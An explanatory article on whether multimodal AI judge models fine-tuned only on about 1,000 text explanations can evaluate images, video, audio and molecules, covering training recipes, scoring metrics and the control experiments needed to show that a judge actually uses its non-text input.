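# Can judge models trained only on text explanations assess images, video, audio and molecules?

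## What is a judge model, and what is said to transfer?

A judge model is an AI model that scores, compares or ranks the outputs of other models. The familiar kind reads two chatbots' written answers to the same question and picks the better one. Suppose a judge trained only on written verdicts about text answers is given a photograph of a park bench and two captions. One caption names the park and says the name is carved into the bench. The other describes the bench and notes that nothing in the picture gives the park's name. The bench has no carving, so the second caption is the right one. The judge may still choose correctly, but it matters whether it does so because of what is in the photograph or because of how the captions read.

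### Why models judge other models

Human opinion is the standard for judge models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website described in the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. Collecting such opinions is slow and expensive, and raters often disagree, so developers turned to automated judges, as Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Much of the confidence in these judges comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), where strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

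Developers use judges to measure models, for instance to rank ten chatbots without hiring raters for each comparison. They also use judges to supply the reward in training, which pushes a model towards outputs the judge scores highly. A similar use is best-of-N, which means sampling N outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. A judge's mistakes do more harm when it supplies the reward. A judge that favours long answers distorts a ranking somewhat, but using its scores as a reward trains the other model to write long answers.

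There are fewer judge models for images, video and sound than for text. Most of them are built for a single task and do poorly on others, according to Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Training a new one normally requires human verdicts on the same kind of material, and these are scarce. Verdicts on text are plentiful, so a judge that could learn from them and then assess other kinds of material is appealing.

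### Preference labels, scores and reasons

Judge models are usually trained on preference labels, each recording which of two or more outputs is better or how good a single output is. For a pair, the record contains the question, any image or sound that goes with it, the two outputs, and the winner.

Some judges turn this into a bare score. The model processes a question and an answer, and a final layer converts the result into one number. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, set out the usual training rule, the Bradley–Terry loss. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to question x. When a is the winner and b the loser, training lowers the quantity

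−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value of σ is the probability, by the judge's reckoning, that a beats b. With equal scores it is 0.5, and with a two points ahead it is about 0.88. Only the gap counts, so the scores have no natural zero.

Other judges first write an explanation in ordinary words, covering what the question asks for, what each answer gets right and where one of them goes wrong. They then give a verdict, which may be a pair of scores or just the name of the winner. The explanation matters for transfer because it contains steps that might apply just as well to a caption or a sound clip, whereas a score alone doesn't show why one answer beat another. However, a model can write a sensible-looking comparison and still base its verdict on something else.

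### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. All its later computation runs on those vectors. A multimodal model adds components that turn other material, such as images or sound, into vectors the same language model can use. An encoder produces the vectors, and a small connecting layer, variously called an adapter, a projector or a merger, reshapes them to fit the language model. The language model, called the backbone, then processes them together with the text.

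Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, puts image vectors into its language model's context like the vectors of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes. The related model Qwen2.5-Omni also handles sound. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), Qwen2.5-Omni cuts a picture into patches 14 pixels wide and merges each block of four, so one vector represents a square of 28 by 28 pixels. One audio vector covers about 40 milliseconds.

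This construction makes transfer conceivable. Training on text may change how the backbone compares two answers, and the same backbone processes the photograph. In *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) relied on this without any further training. They blended the backbone weights of a text-only judge into an image model built from the same language model, and left the vision encoder unchanged. A shared vector space only ensures that image vectors and word vectors can enter the same computation. Whether a picture of a bench and the word "bench" have similar effects there depends on how many paired images and texts the model learned from.

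### Judging text about an image, and judging the image

Two quite different jobs go by the name of multimodal judging, and Wang and colleagues separate them by what the judge receives.

In understanding tasks, the judge compares two text answers to a question about one image or video. The park bench example is a task of this kind, and so is comparing two written explanations of why a molecule does or does not pass through a membrane. In generation tasks, the judge receives a text description and two images or videos that other models made from it, and decides which fits the description better. Scoring the naturalness of a synthetic voice is also a generation task, though the judge often hears and scores one clip at a time.

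Success at judging generated images is more direct evidence that a judge uses its non-text input than success at judging captions. In an understanding task, the answers being compared are all text, so a judge with no access to the photograph can still notice that one is vague, off the point or self-contradictory, and may well beat chance that way. In a generation task, the judge compares the images themselves, so without them it can only guess. Good results on captions therefore need further checks before anyone can conclude that the judge uses the image.

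### The claim, in three parts

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of the claim in *FLEX-Judge*, concluding that a little well-chosen text can produce "an effective MLLM judge" (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model) without big collections of labelled multimodal examples. They took versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on about 1,000 written explanations of text-only verdicts. They report good results on images, video and audio, and on molecules with a third model. LLaVA-Critic, an earlier image judge they use for comparison, was trained on 113,000 image-text evaluation examples.

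Models that handle many languages often improve in all of them after training on a task in one. Ko and colleagues hypothesize that training on text alone may likewise improve a multimodal model's work on other modalities, if the model has learned a unified representation across them. Their judge models are also small, so the 2023 agreement figures do not show that these models are reliable. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) notes that, in general, results for strong judges do not establish the reliability of smaller ones.

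The claim that a model is "an effective judge" can be split into three claims, each stronger than the one before. Evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

**The verdict format transfers.** After training on text, the judge writes an explanation and then a usable verdict even when the prompt contains an image or a sound. Ko and colleagues give good evidence for this. Their prompt for judging edited images offers four verdicts, including "both are bad", and their prompt for speech requires a score to one decimal place. The judge followed both formats, though neither occurs in the training data. This transfer is useful but modest, because a model that rambles or gives no clear verdict will do badly on any test, and learning to answer in the right format can therefore raise its accuracy without improving its judgement.

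**The judge carries over from text its criteria for a good answer and a routine for comparing two answers.** Commonly used prompts list accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail as criteria. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, observe that only accuracy requires the image, while the other four can be judged from the answers alone. A judge may therefore apply most of its criteria competently without examining the material itself.

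**The judge applies the criteria to what it perceives.** At this step, the verdict depends on what the image, sound or molecule contains, which researchers call grounding. The park bench example, from Zou and colleagues, shows how the criteria can transfer while this last step fails. Their image judge chose the more specific and informative answer, which included an invented name for the park. When they asked the same model directly for the park's name, it correctly replied that the picture did not show it. Park and colleagues also distinguish what a judge can make out in an image from what an answer asserts about it. In their account, a judge may read the image correctly when asked and still score the answers by their own assertions.

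A high score on a benchmark of text answers is, by itself, evidence only that the format and the criteria transfer. Most people who hear that a text-trained judge "can assess images" will think that grounding transfers too.

When Ko and colleagues write that their judges use no modality-specific supervision, or label them "training-free" in their tables, they mean that the models had no multimodal data in their training *as judges*. The models had already been trained on many images. According to the Qwen Team, Qwen2.5-Omni was first trained on a large collection of image-text and audio-text pairs, then on 800 billion tokens of image and video data, 300 billion of audio, and 100 billion of video with sound, and after that on conversations about pictures and recordings. The thousand text explanations replace the labelled verdicts, but not this earlier training. The method therefore cannot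 be used for a modality in which no such pretrained model exists.

### How the results are scored

Every measure used to test these judges compares their output with human verdicts, or with verdicts that humans have checked.

For pairs, the measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the output that people preferred. The result depends on whether ties are included. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that appears in nearly all of this research, reports accuracy both ways. GPT-4V, the strongest judge tested, reached 0.636 with ties and 0.773 without.

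The gap between scores with and without ties can be far larger, and neither score is much use without the other. Ko and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 35.3% with ties and 100.0% without on the safety portion of MJ-Bench, a test of judges for generated images. Each pair has a preferred image, so GPT-4o most likely called a tie on almost two-thirds of the pairs and was right about all the rest.

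Whether a judge scores answers separately or compares them directly also affects how often they tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers one at a time used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of answer pairs tied. When asked directly which of two answers was better, it almost always picked one.

*Chance level* is the score a judge would get by guessing. It is 50% for a choice between two answers and 25% where there are four possible verdicts. *Judge Anything* (2025), a benchmark that covers many modalities, has three options ("first", "second" and "tie"), so evenly spread guesses would score about 33%. Published tables often omit chance level, but Li and colleagues include it for VL-RewardBench, a set of deliberately hard image questions. Llama-3.2-Vision, an ordinary multimodal model not trained as a judge, scored 42.9%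 on that benchmark, compared with 50% for random choice. A judge can therefore score well above its base model and still do no better than chance.

Marks on a scale are assessed by their *correlation with human scores*. The Pearson correlation is 1 when the judge's marks rise exactly linearly with the human marks, 0 when there is no linear relation, and negative when they tend to move in opposite directions. Spearman correlation compares rank order instead, ignoring the size of the gaps. Neither measure changes if a judge is one point too generous throughout. Giving nearly everything the same mark is a more serious fault. Chen and colleagues attributed Gemini's correlation of 0.304, against 0.490 for GPT-4V, mainly to its tendency to give about 4 out of 5.

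For three or more outputs, the judge ranks them in an order such as BACD, which is scored by *ranking distance* (normalised Levenshtein distance). This is the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the judge's order into the human one, divided by the number of letters, so lower is better. The scale is coarse with only four outputs. If the human order is ABCD, BACD swaps only one pair of neighbours but scores 0.5, while a random order averages about 0.66.

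## What evidence would show that transfer has happened?

Suppose a text-trained judge picks the better of two image captions 66% of the time. That score alone can't show that what the judge learned from text transferred to images. The model may have had the skill before it was trained as a judge, it may have learned only to state its verdict in the format the scoring program expects, or it may be picking whichever caption is better written. Researchers distinguish between these explanations with controls, which are extra runs that differ from the main test in one respect.

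| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Untouched base model | The model could already do this before its training as a judge |
| Model trained on format alone | The judge learned only to give a usable verdict |
| Blank input | The judge picks the better-written answer |
| Swapped or mismatched input | Any image would shift the verdict, whatever it shows |
| Answers altered only in a perceptual detail | The judge rejects wrong answers for their poor reasoning or style |
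| Caption passed to a text-only judge | A written description would serve as well as the image |
| Judge trained on equally good labels from the target modality | Text training looks good only because the competing judges had worse data |

### The base model and the answer format

The base model should judge the same pairs as the trained judge, with the same prompt and scoring rules. Ko and colleagues ran the base model, Qwen2.5-VL, on the image pairs in MLLM-as-a-Judge where humans had a preference. It chose correctly 42.5% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the text-trained judge. Because the base model scored well below the 50% expected by chance, it was probably losing points for something other than poor judgement, such as declaring ties or never naming a winner. About a third of the 23-point gain only brings the score up to chance.

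Answer format can have a very large effect on measured gains. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied four pairs of models, each consisting of a base language model and a version trained further on mathematics. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher when graded by programs taken from public code. Some of those programs accepted an answer only inside a special box. The trained models used the box more often, while the base models tended to write "The correct answer is B" in running text and got no credit. When Lyu re-scored the same outputs with one program that accepted either form, the average gain fell to 4.0 points, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. In a larger pair, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, format accounted for almost none of the gain. These models were answering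 exam questions, but judge benchmarks have the same weakness because a program has to find the verdict in a long explanation.

Re-scoring stored outputs takes little compute and corrects verdicts that the program parsed incorrectly. It doesn't help when the base model produces rambling text with no verdict. In that case, researchers need a model trained on format alone, for example on the same thousand prompts in the same layout but with the winner assigned at random. Any gain over the base model then comes from format.

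Ko and colleagues' closest test is an answer-first variant, trained to give its verdict before its explanation. On image pairs with ties included, the base model scored 42.3%, the answer-first variant 52.1% and the full judge 53.8%. On VL-RewardBench, they scored 36.3%, 39.3% and 48.6%. The variant also learned from real verdicts, so its gains combine learning the format with learning to judge. Still, most of the improvement on the first benchmark evidently didn't require reasoning before the verdict.

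### Taking the input away

In the blank-input control, the judge receives the same question and answers, but with a grey rectangle in place of the image, silence in place of the recording, or nothing at all. Any remaining accuracy above chance must come from the text. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) turned this control into a measure called multi-modal gain, a model's score with images minus its score without them.

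A text-trained judge needs one more subtraction, because its base model already made some use of the image:

input-dependent gain = (trained judge with input − trained judge without) − (base model with input − base model without)

Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| Accuracy in % (invented) | With image | Without image | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 66 | 60 | 6 |
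| Base model | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| Gain from training | 14 | 12 | 2 |

Training raised the judge's accuracy by 14 points with the image and by 12 points without it, so only 2 of the 14 points depend on the image. Readers could not see this in a table that reported only the with-image results.

The input-dependent gain of a text-trained model can be larger. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on geometry questions, one with the diagrams and one without, by rewarding correct answers. The copy trained without diagrams gained 13.7 points over the base model when tested with diagrams and 4.4 points when tested without them, so its input-dependent gain was 9.3 points, compared with 20.2 for the copy trained with diagrams. Better answer formatting doesn't explain these results, because the pattern held on questions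 where the base model had already given a readable answer.

These models solved problems rather than judged answers, but the experiment shows that a model can learn from text alone to make better use of an image, which is different from learning to see better. In a further test, a copy trained on grey rectangles improved by 13.8 points at reading the value of a marked point but did not improve at finding a point from its name.

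The formula can hide real transfer if the base model often fails to name a winner when the image is missing, because those failures enlarge the second bracket. Publishing the share of readable verdicts in all four runs would expose this. Images also have to improve accuracy substantially on the benchmark. In the ten domains that *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) covers, images added between 1.2 and 77.3 points of accuracy. Where an image adds only about one point, even an excellent judge will show almost no input-dependent gain.

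Guessing causes trouble when researchers report a ratio instead of a difference. In the invented example, the trained judge keeps 60/66 of its accuracy without the image, or 91%. Much of that is what a coin toss would earn. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract chance first:

(accuracy without input − chance) / (accuracy with input − chance)

With chance at 50%, this gives 10/16, so the judge keeps about 63% of its above-chance accuracy. Correcting for chance can lower the figure considerably. On two benchmarks, BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a 3-billion-parameter model kept 83% and 85% of its accuracy without images. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%.

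The wording of the blank-input prompt also affects the result. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, often describing images they had not been given. Telling one of these models that the image was missing and asking it to guess lowered its accuracy markedly. A researcher who adds such a notice will therefore tend to overstate how much the judge relies on the image.

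*The Expense of Seeing* (2026) raises a more basic objection: when a model fails after losing information it needed, the failure can't be attributed to an inability to process vision. The blank-input control measures how much the judge depends on the image, not whether it reads the image correctly.

### Changing what the input shows

Swapping the image for another keeps a picture in the prompt and lets the researcher see whether the verdict follows it, but a changed verdict is not enough to show that the judge used the picture's content. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen image-capable judges 200 sentences containing phrases such as "kick the bucket" and asked them to label how literally each phrase was meant, going by the sentence alone and ignoring any picture. Adding a picture of the correct meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding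 a picture of the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. Where the two pictures produced different labels, only 37% of the differences went towards the meaning that the misleading picture showed. Because the judges were told to ignore the pictures, the study doesn't measure how well they can use one, but it does mean that a swap test has to check the direction of each change.

The cleanest design uses a replacement that reverses the correct verdict. For the park bench in the previous section, this could be a second photograph in which the park's name really is carved into the wood, so that the caption reporting the carving becomes the better of the two. A judge that ignores the photographs gives the same verdict both times and is wrong once. Ye and colleagues used this design for questions about plotted points, moving the lowest point while leaving the question unchanged. They gave credit only when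 the model got both versions right, so a model that consistently ignored the image scored zero. Some models do badly on easier swaps. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object a question was about with a different one, and six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

Tests on video with sound need to swap the audio and the picture separately, because a judge might infer the sound from the picture. A training rule in *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) would also work well as a test. If a question is about the sound, changing the sound should reverse the model's preference, and changing the picture should not affect it.

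Researchers can also keep the image and alter the answer. Park and colleagues started from correct answers and had a generative model change one visible attribute, such as a colour, a count or a position, while preserving the wording and the reasoning. They discarded any edit that left the answer correct. They then made another version in which the reasoning was also faulty. Judges rejected the answers with both errors much more easily, since faulty reasoning can be detected without looking at the image. A benchmark full of answers that are wrong in several ways at once will therefore overstate how well a judge assesses images if that judge relies mostly on the text.

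Park and colleagues also asked the judge the visual question directly, which separates errors in perception from failures to use what the judge perceived correctly.

However, a judge may be able to spot edited answers from the text alone. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines POVID, a preference dataset whose bad answers contain deliberately inserted errors. A judge trained and tested on it without images was right 99.5% of the time, because the insertions often added description unrelated to the question. Altered answers therefore need their own blank-input run. If the text doesn't reveal which answer was altered, accuracy without the image should drop to chance.

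### Replacing the input with words

A judge may use an image only for information that a written description could supply. Researchers can test this by having one model describe the image, then giving the description, the question and the answers to a text-only judge. If the text-only judge does as well as the one that sees the image, adding an image encoder has brought no measurable benefit on that benchmark.

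Li and colleagues, who blended a text-only judge into an image model, ran this comparison on VL-RewardBench. One of their blended judges scored 57.9% and the caption route 43.8%, but the caption route is a weak baseline because it did worse than random guessing. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), however, language models that received only text agreed better with people who had seen the images than multimodal models that received both the text and the images.

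A test on video clips gives some indication of how well a model can interpret video from text alone. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, collected 1,000 short social-media videos whose jokes or social points are never stated outright. Models had to explain what each clip really meant, and an AI judge marked their explanations out of 12 by comparing them with ones written by people. The researchers also used one program to transcribe the speech and another to extract any on-screen writing, then gave only this text to a model from the same family as one of the multimodal systems. It scored 4.00, about 80% of the multimodal model's 4.98. A different AI judge gave both models much higher marks, but the text-only score was still 82% of the multimodal one.

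The share recovered varied widely around the 80% average. On the 650 clips whose point lay in the audio, mostly speech, the text version recovered 86% of the multimodal score. On the 37 clips that depended on both the on-screen writing and the picture, it recovered 28%. That last group is small, but a drop is expected there because neither program described what the picture showed. A pipeline with good captions might have recovered more. The test used models that explain videos, so the 80% applies to that task and does not estimate how judges behave. It does show that a benchmark made up entirely of videos can still mostly test reading, and that a judge's results are easier to interpret when researchers break them down by where the decisive information lies.

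### A fair comparison with labelled judges

A text-trained judge may beat one trained on images simply because its training data was better. Ko and colleagues' text-trained judge did better than a version trained on about 1,000 image-text evaluations, but they acknowledge that the image data may have been of lower quality because it didn't go through the same check against GPT-4o's scores. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of modality from the effect of filtering.

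A fair comparison would train both judges from the same base model, on the same number of examples, with explanations from the same source and the same filter for quality and difficulty. The remaining gap would then measure what labels from the target modality add. The input-dependent gain of 2 points in the invented example would be respectable if a judge trained on equally good image labels gained 3, but poor if it gained 10.

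## How is a multimodal judge trained on text alone?

Ko and colleagues used an existing text judge, JudgeLRM-7B, to generate scores and explanations for 100,000 pairs of written answers. They discarded about 80,000 of the results because the scores didn't match earlier ones from GPT-4, and kept about 1,000 long explanations from the rest. Then they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to reproduce those explanations and their scores, which produced the judges Flex-VL-7B and Flex-Omni-7B. Each training run took about an hour and a half on two graphics cards.

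### The answer pairs and GPT-4's scores

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) built the set of answer pairs for training text judges. They took 105,000 questions and tasks from public collections of chatbot instructions, gathered answers from 11 open models, and drew two answers at random for each question. GPT-4 scored both answers and gave its reasons. One question was how many albums a band with two albums would have had if it had released two more. GPT-4 gave a score of 10 to the answer "4" and a score of 1 to an answer that broke off before reaching a number.

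Zhu and colleagues set aside 5,000 pairs for testing and checked those themselves, correcting scores to fit human preference. They describe no such check for the 100,000 training pairs, which Ko and colleagues used. Ko and colleagues attribute the stored scores to GPT-4o, but they come from the older GPT-4.

GPT-4's scores also depended on whether it was given a reference answer. When Zhu and colleagues had it judge the same pairs again with one, it scored most of them differently. A judge model that matches a stored GPT-4 score may therefore not match the score GPT-4 would have given with a reference answer.

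Ko and colleagues wanted a judge that gives its reasons before its scores. GPT-4's own reasons were unsuitable because they are short and come after the scores, so the team needed a different source of reasons.

### How JudgeLRM learned to explain its verdicts

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model, on the same 100,000 pairs. For each pair, the model wrote an explanation followed by two scores from 1 to 10. A formula compared these scores with GPT-4's to calculate a reward, the number that training is designed to raise.

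| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Layout | 1 if the explanation and scores are where they should be; −0.5 for a score outside the scale; −1 for severe errors |
| Winner | 2 for the same winner as GPT-4 (or a tie where GPT-4 had one); otherwise −1.5 |
| Closeness | 1 if both scores match exactly; 0.6 if the winner is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2; otherwise 0 |
| Gap | 0.2 if the winner is right and the scores are at least as far apart as GPT-4's; otherwise 0 |

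One user in the dataset asked for help getting an ex-boyfriend back. The first answer kindly declined and suggested talking to a friend or a counsellor, while the second went off topic into advertisements. GPT-4 scored them 8 and 4. A smaller version of JudgeLRM scored them 7 and 3, which earned it 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8 out of a possible 4.2. If it had scored them 3 and 7, it would have earned −0.5.

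This calculation doesn't include the content of the explanation. In the same example, the model arrived at "around 6" for the first answer in its reasoning, then gave it 7. Reinforcement learning improves the explanations only to the extent that better ones lead to better scores, so an explanation can receive the full reward and still contain a false statement.

The method produced a better judge of text. On PandaLM, a test set of about 1,000 pairs with human verdicts, the starting model had an F1 score of 59.8 (F1 combines how often a judge's verdicts are right with how many of the correct verdicts it finds). The same model trained to imitate GPT-4's judgements reached 68.0, and JudgeLRM-7B reached 75.1. Chen and colleagues attribute JudgeLRM's lead to its reasoning. On questions about office software, where they rated about 7% of pairs as needing reasoning, JudgeLRM did no better than the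 model trained to imitate GPT-4. On entertainment questions, where the figure was 29%, JudgeLRM was 4.5 points ahead. The comparison covers only five categories, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

### From 100,000 explanations to 1,000

Ko and colleagues ran JudgeLRM-7B over all the training pairs at a low temperature, so that it nearly always chose its most probable wording. They then removed the explanations whose ratings disagreed with GPT-4's, which left about 20,000.

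JudgeLRM-7B picks the same winner as GPT-4 on about 84% of the JudgeLM test pairs, so a filter on the winner alone would have kept about 84,000 explanations. Only 20,000 were kept, which suggests that the scores also had to match. Such a filter removes many sound verdicts along with the bad ones, since giving 7 and 3 where GPT-4 gave 8 and 4 is hardly a mistake. It may also favour easy pairs, on which two judges are more likely to give identical scores.

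Ko and colleagues then selected explanations by length. For comparisons, they took the 500 longest, all with more than 750 tokens on the two answers together. They made another 500 examples of a judge scoring a single answer by taking comparisons with more than 375 tokens on the first answer and removing everything about the second.

The following example is a shortened version of JudgeLRM-7B's verdict on a PandaLM question. It has the same layout as the training data. The full explanation is about 350 words, shorter than the explanations Ko and colleagues looked for.

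| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Write study notes on the history of the USA |
| First answer | Repeats that the country has had a long and tumultuous history, and puts its founding in 1775 |
| Second answer | Lists 14 dated events, from the founding in 1776 to the 21st Amendment in 1933 |
| Explanation | The first answer is vague and repetitive, and names few events or dates. The second lists important events with correct dates. The first also gets the founding date wrong, since the Declaration of Independence dates from 1776. Study notes should identify key events, so the second answer is more useful. |
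| Scores | 2 and 9 |

The model trained to imitate GPT-4 gave both answers a 5 and called both relevant and accurate. All three human raters preferred the second.

Ko and colleagues would turn this example into a single-answer one by deleting the second answer, its score and the remarks about it, leaving the first answer with a 2. They also converted some randomly chosen examples to a five-point scale by halving the scores, which would make these 1 and 4.5. This variety teaches a judge to follow the format set in the prompt. Models trained without it often failed to follow the instructions when a test called for a different kind of verdict.

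### What the fine-tuning changes

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. The model receives the prompt x, which contains the question and the answers, and learns to predict the explanation and scores one token at a time. If y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the tokens of that text, training lowers

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over all T tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

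This loss treats a wrong score like any other badly predicted token, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss acts directly on the gap between the winner's and loser's scores. In an explanation of 750 tokens, the scores and the markers around them make up perhaps 1% of the text, so nearly everything the model learns comes from the wording of the comparison. Because the scores come last, the model learns to predict them from the explanation as well as from the answers.

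Ko and colleagues trained for one pass over the data, two examples at a time, which makes at most about 500 small updates to the weights. None of the examples contains an image or a sound, so the encoders never run during training and only the backbone changes. Flex-VL-7B therefore still processes photographs with the vision encoder that Alibaba trained.

At test time, the image is added to the text prompt. The instructions for running the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, place the image before the question and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The judge has to score two assistants from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The prompt doesn't mention the image and contains no instruction to check the answers against it. The program also starts the judge's reply with the marker that opens an explanation, so the judge can't begin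 with a verdict.

For other tasks, Ko and colleagues rewrote the prompt. In one of their speech examples, the prompt tells the judge to rate the quality of a recording and ignore what the speaker says. The judge gave a badly distorted clip 1.0 out of 5, close to the 1.2 that people had given it. Yet its explanation included a separate heading for relevance and accuracy, both criteria from the text prompt, and a complaint that the words "rice of third film" made no sense. This is a single example that the researchers chose to show, but it suggests that a judge can apply its text criteria to material where they don't belong.

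Some of the judges' habits with ties may also come from the training data. A judge that scores two answers separately on a ten-point scale seldom gives both the same score, as Chen and colleagues observed of JudgeLRM. Flex-VL-7B and Flex-Omni-7B also declare fewer ties than people do on image questions. Their position bias is harder to trace to the training data, because Flex-Omni-7B tends to favour the first answer, whereas JudgeLRM-7B leaned towards the second.

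### Where preference labels still enter

The recipe uses no preference labels on images or sound, but it relies on far more text labels than the figure of 1,000 examples suggests. GPT-4's scores provided the reward for training JudgeLRM and were later used to select which of JudgeLRM's explanations to keep. Flex-VL-7B therefore depends on 100,000 scored pairs of text answers, nearly as many as the 113,000 image-text examples used to train LLaVA-Critic. Comparing 1,000 with 113,000 counts only the last step of Flex-VL-7B's recipe but all of LLaVA-Critic's.

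Training on text still avoids much of the work of collecting data. The text scores already existed, JudgeLRM is public, and the same thousand explanations can be used to train any multimodal model with a suitable backbone. Ko and colleagues reused them unchanged for their molecule judge. LLaVA-Critic's data covers images, so a speech judge built the same way would need a new dataset.

The backbone, Qwen2.5-VL, had already learned from modality-specific labels before Ko and colleagues began. According to Alibaba's technical report, its last stage of training was direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred of two answers more probable and the rejected one less so. That stage used preference data on image-text material as well as on text. Those labels taught the model to write better answers about images, not to judge other models' answers, though the two skills are likely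 to overlap.

This does not affect the measured gain over the base model, because both models had the same earlier training. But the results for Flex-VL-7B don't show that a thousand text explanations would produce as large a gain in a model that had never been trained on image preferences.

Ko and colleagues settled on 1,000 examples after seeing that larger amounts of text damaged the models' abilities with non-text material. A developer working on a modality with no test data could not check for this damage, and would have to hope that the right number for images was also right for that modality.

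### More text makes a better text judge and a worse image judge

Text-only judges generally improve with more training data. Zhu and colleagues' judges improved as the training set grew from 3,500 to 100,000 pairs. Ko and colleagues also expected more data to improve their judges on text, but they used only 1,000 of their 20,000 filtered explanations because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task overwrites weights that a model needs for another. The same backbone weights process words and image vectors, and training on text alone does not penalize changes that make the model worse at processing images.

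A thousand training examples seem to have been enough for Flex-VL-7B to judge text about as well as its teacher, JudgeLRM-7B. On the JudgeLM test pairs, Flex-VL-7B agreed with GPT-4 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for JudgeLRM-7B when Ko and colleagues ran it themselves. On PandaLM, Flex-VL-7B agreed with human verdicts 76.8% of the time and JudgeLRM-7B 76.4%. Chen and colleagues had reported slightly higher figures for JudgeLRM, 83.7% and 78.3%, so these results don't establish that Flex-VL-7B is better. Flex-VL-7B was trained on 1% as many examples as JudgeLRM, but producing those examples depended on JudgeLRM's own training.

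To check for forgetting at this size, Ko and colleagues gave the judge two tests of ordinary question answering about images.

| Accuracy in % | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Flex-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in pictures) | 80.8 | 80.3 |
| OK-VQA (questions that also need outside knowledge) | 67.5 | 72.1 |

The model scored slightly lower on the test that depends more on seeing clearly and higher on the one where knowledge and reasoning can help, but two tests are too few to conclude much from that difference. The results do make it unlikely that training on a thousand examples seriously damaged the model's vision in general, although neither test measures fine distinctions, such as which of two generated images is slightly blurred.

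There has to be enough training text to teach the judging routine, but not so much that the model loses its other abilities. Ko and colleagues found an amount that worked for two closely related 7-billion-parameter models. A different backbone, or one with a weaker connection to its encoder, could start to lose those abilities with less text.

### Which explanations to keep

Because so few examples can be used, their selection matters. Ko and colleagues found that long, filtered explanations trained a better judge than randomly chosen ones. Filtering may help because it removes verdicts that GPT-4's scores contradict, and length may help because long explanations tend to cover more of the differences between the answers.

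Length alone probably doesn't help. Chen and colleagues added a small bonus to JudgeLRM's reward whenever its reasoning exceeded 120 tokens. Its agreement with human verdicts stayed at 78.3%, but its F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3. A model rewarded for length can pad its explanations, whereas without that reward, a long explanation is more likely to be the result of a difficult pair. The two experiments are therefore compatible, but they give a reason not to make explanations longer on purpose.

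The size of the backbone also matters. Ko and colleagues trained versions with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on the same data. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the correlation with human scores rose with size from 0.176 to 0.332 to 0.361, and accuracy on pairs with ties rose from 49.3% to 53.8% to 58.7%. But on the part of VL-RewardBench that tests for invented details, the largest model did slightly worse than the middle one, with scores of 36.9%, 43.4% and 41.9% from smallest to largest. Ko and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model by training small additions to the weights instead of the weights themselves, which could partly explain the difference. A larger language model might also help less when the difficulty lies in checking an answer against the picture.

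### How much depends on reasoning first

The answer-first variant was trained on the same examples, but with the scores placed before the explanations. Comparing it with the base model and the full judge roughly shows how much of the improvement requires reasoning before scoring.

| Flex-VL-7B | Base model | Answer-first variant | Full judge | Share of the gain already reached by the variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
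| Single scores (correlation with human scores) | 0.165 | 0.290 | 0.332 | 75% |
| Pairs with ties (accuracy) | 0.423 | 0.521 | 0.538 | 85% |
| VL-RewardBench (accuracy in %) | 36.3 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 24% |

The share is the variant's gain over the base model divided by the full judge's gain. For single scores, that is (0.290 − 0.165) / (0.332 − 0.165), or 0.125 / 0.167.

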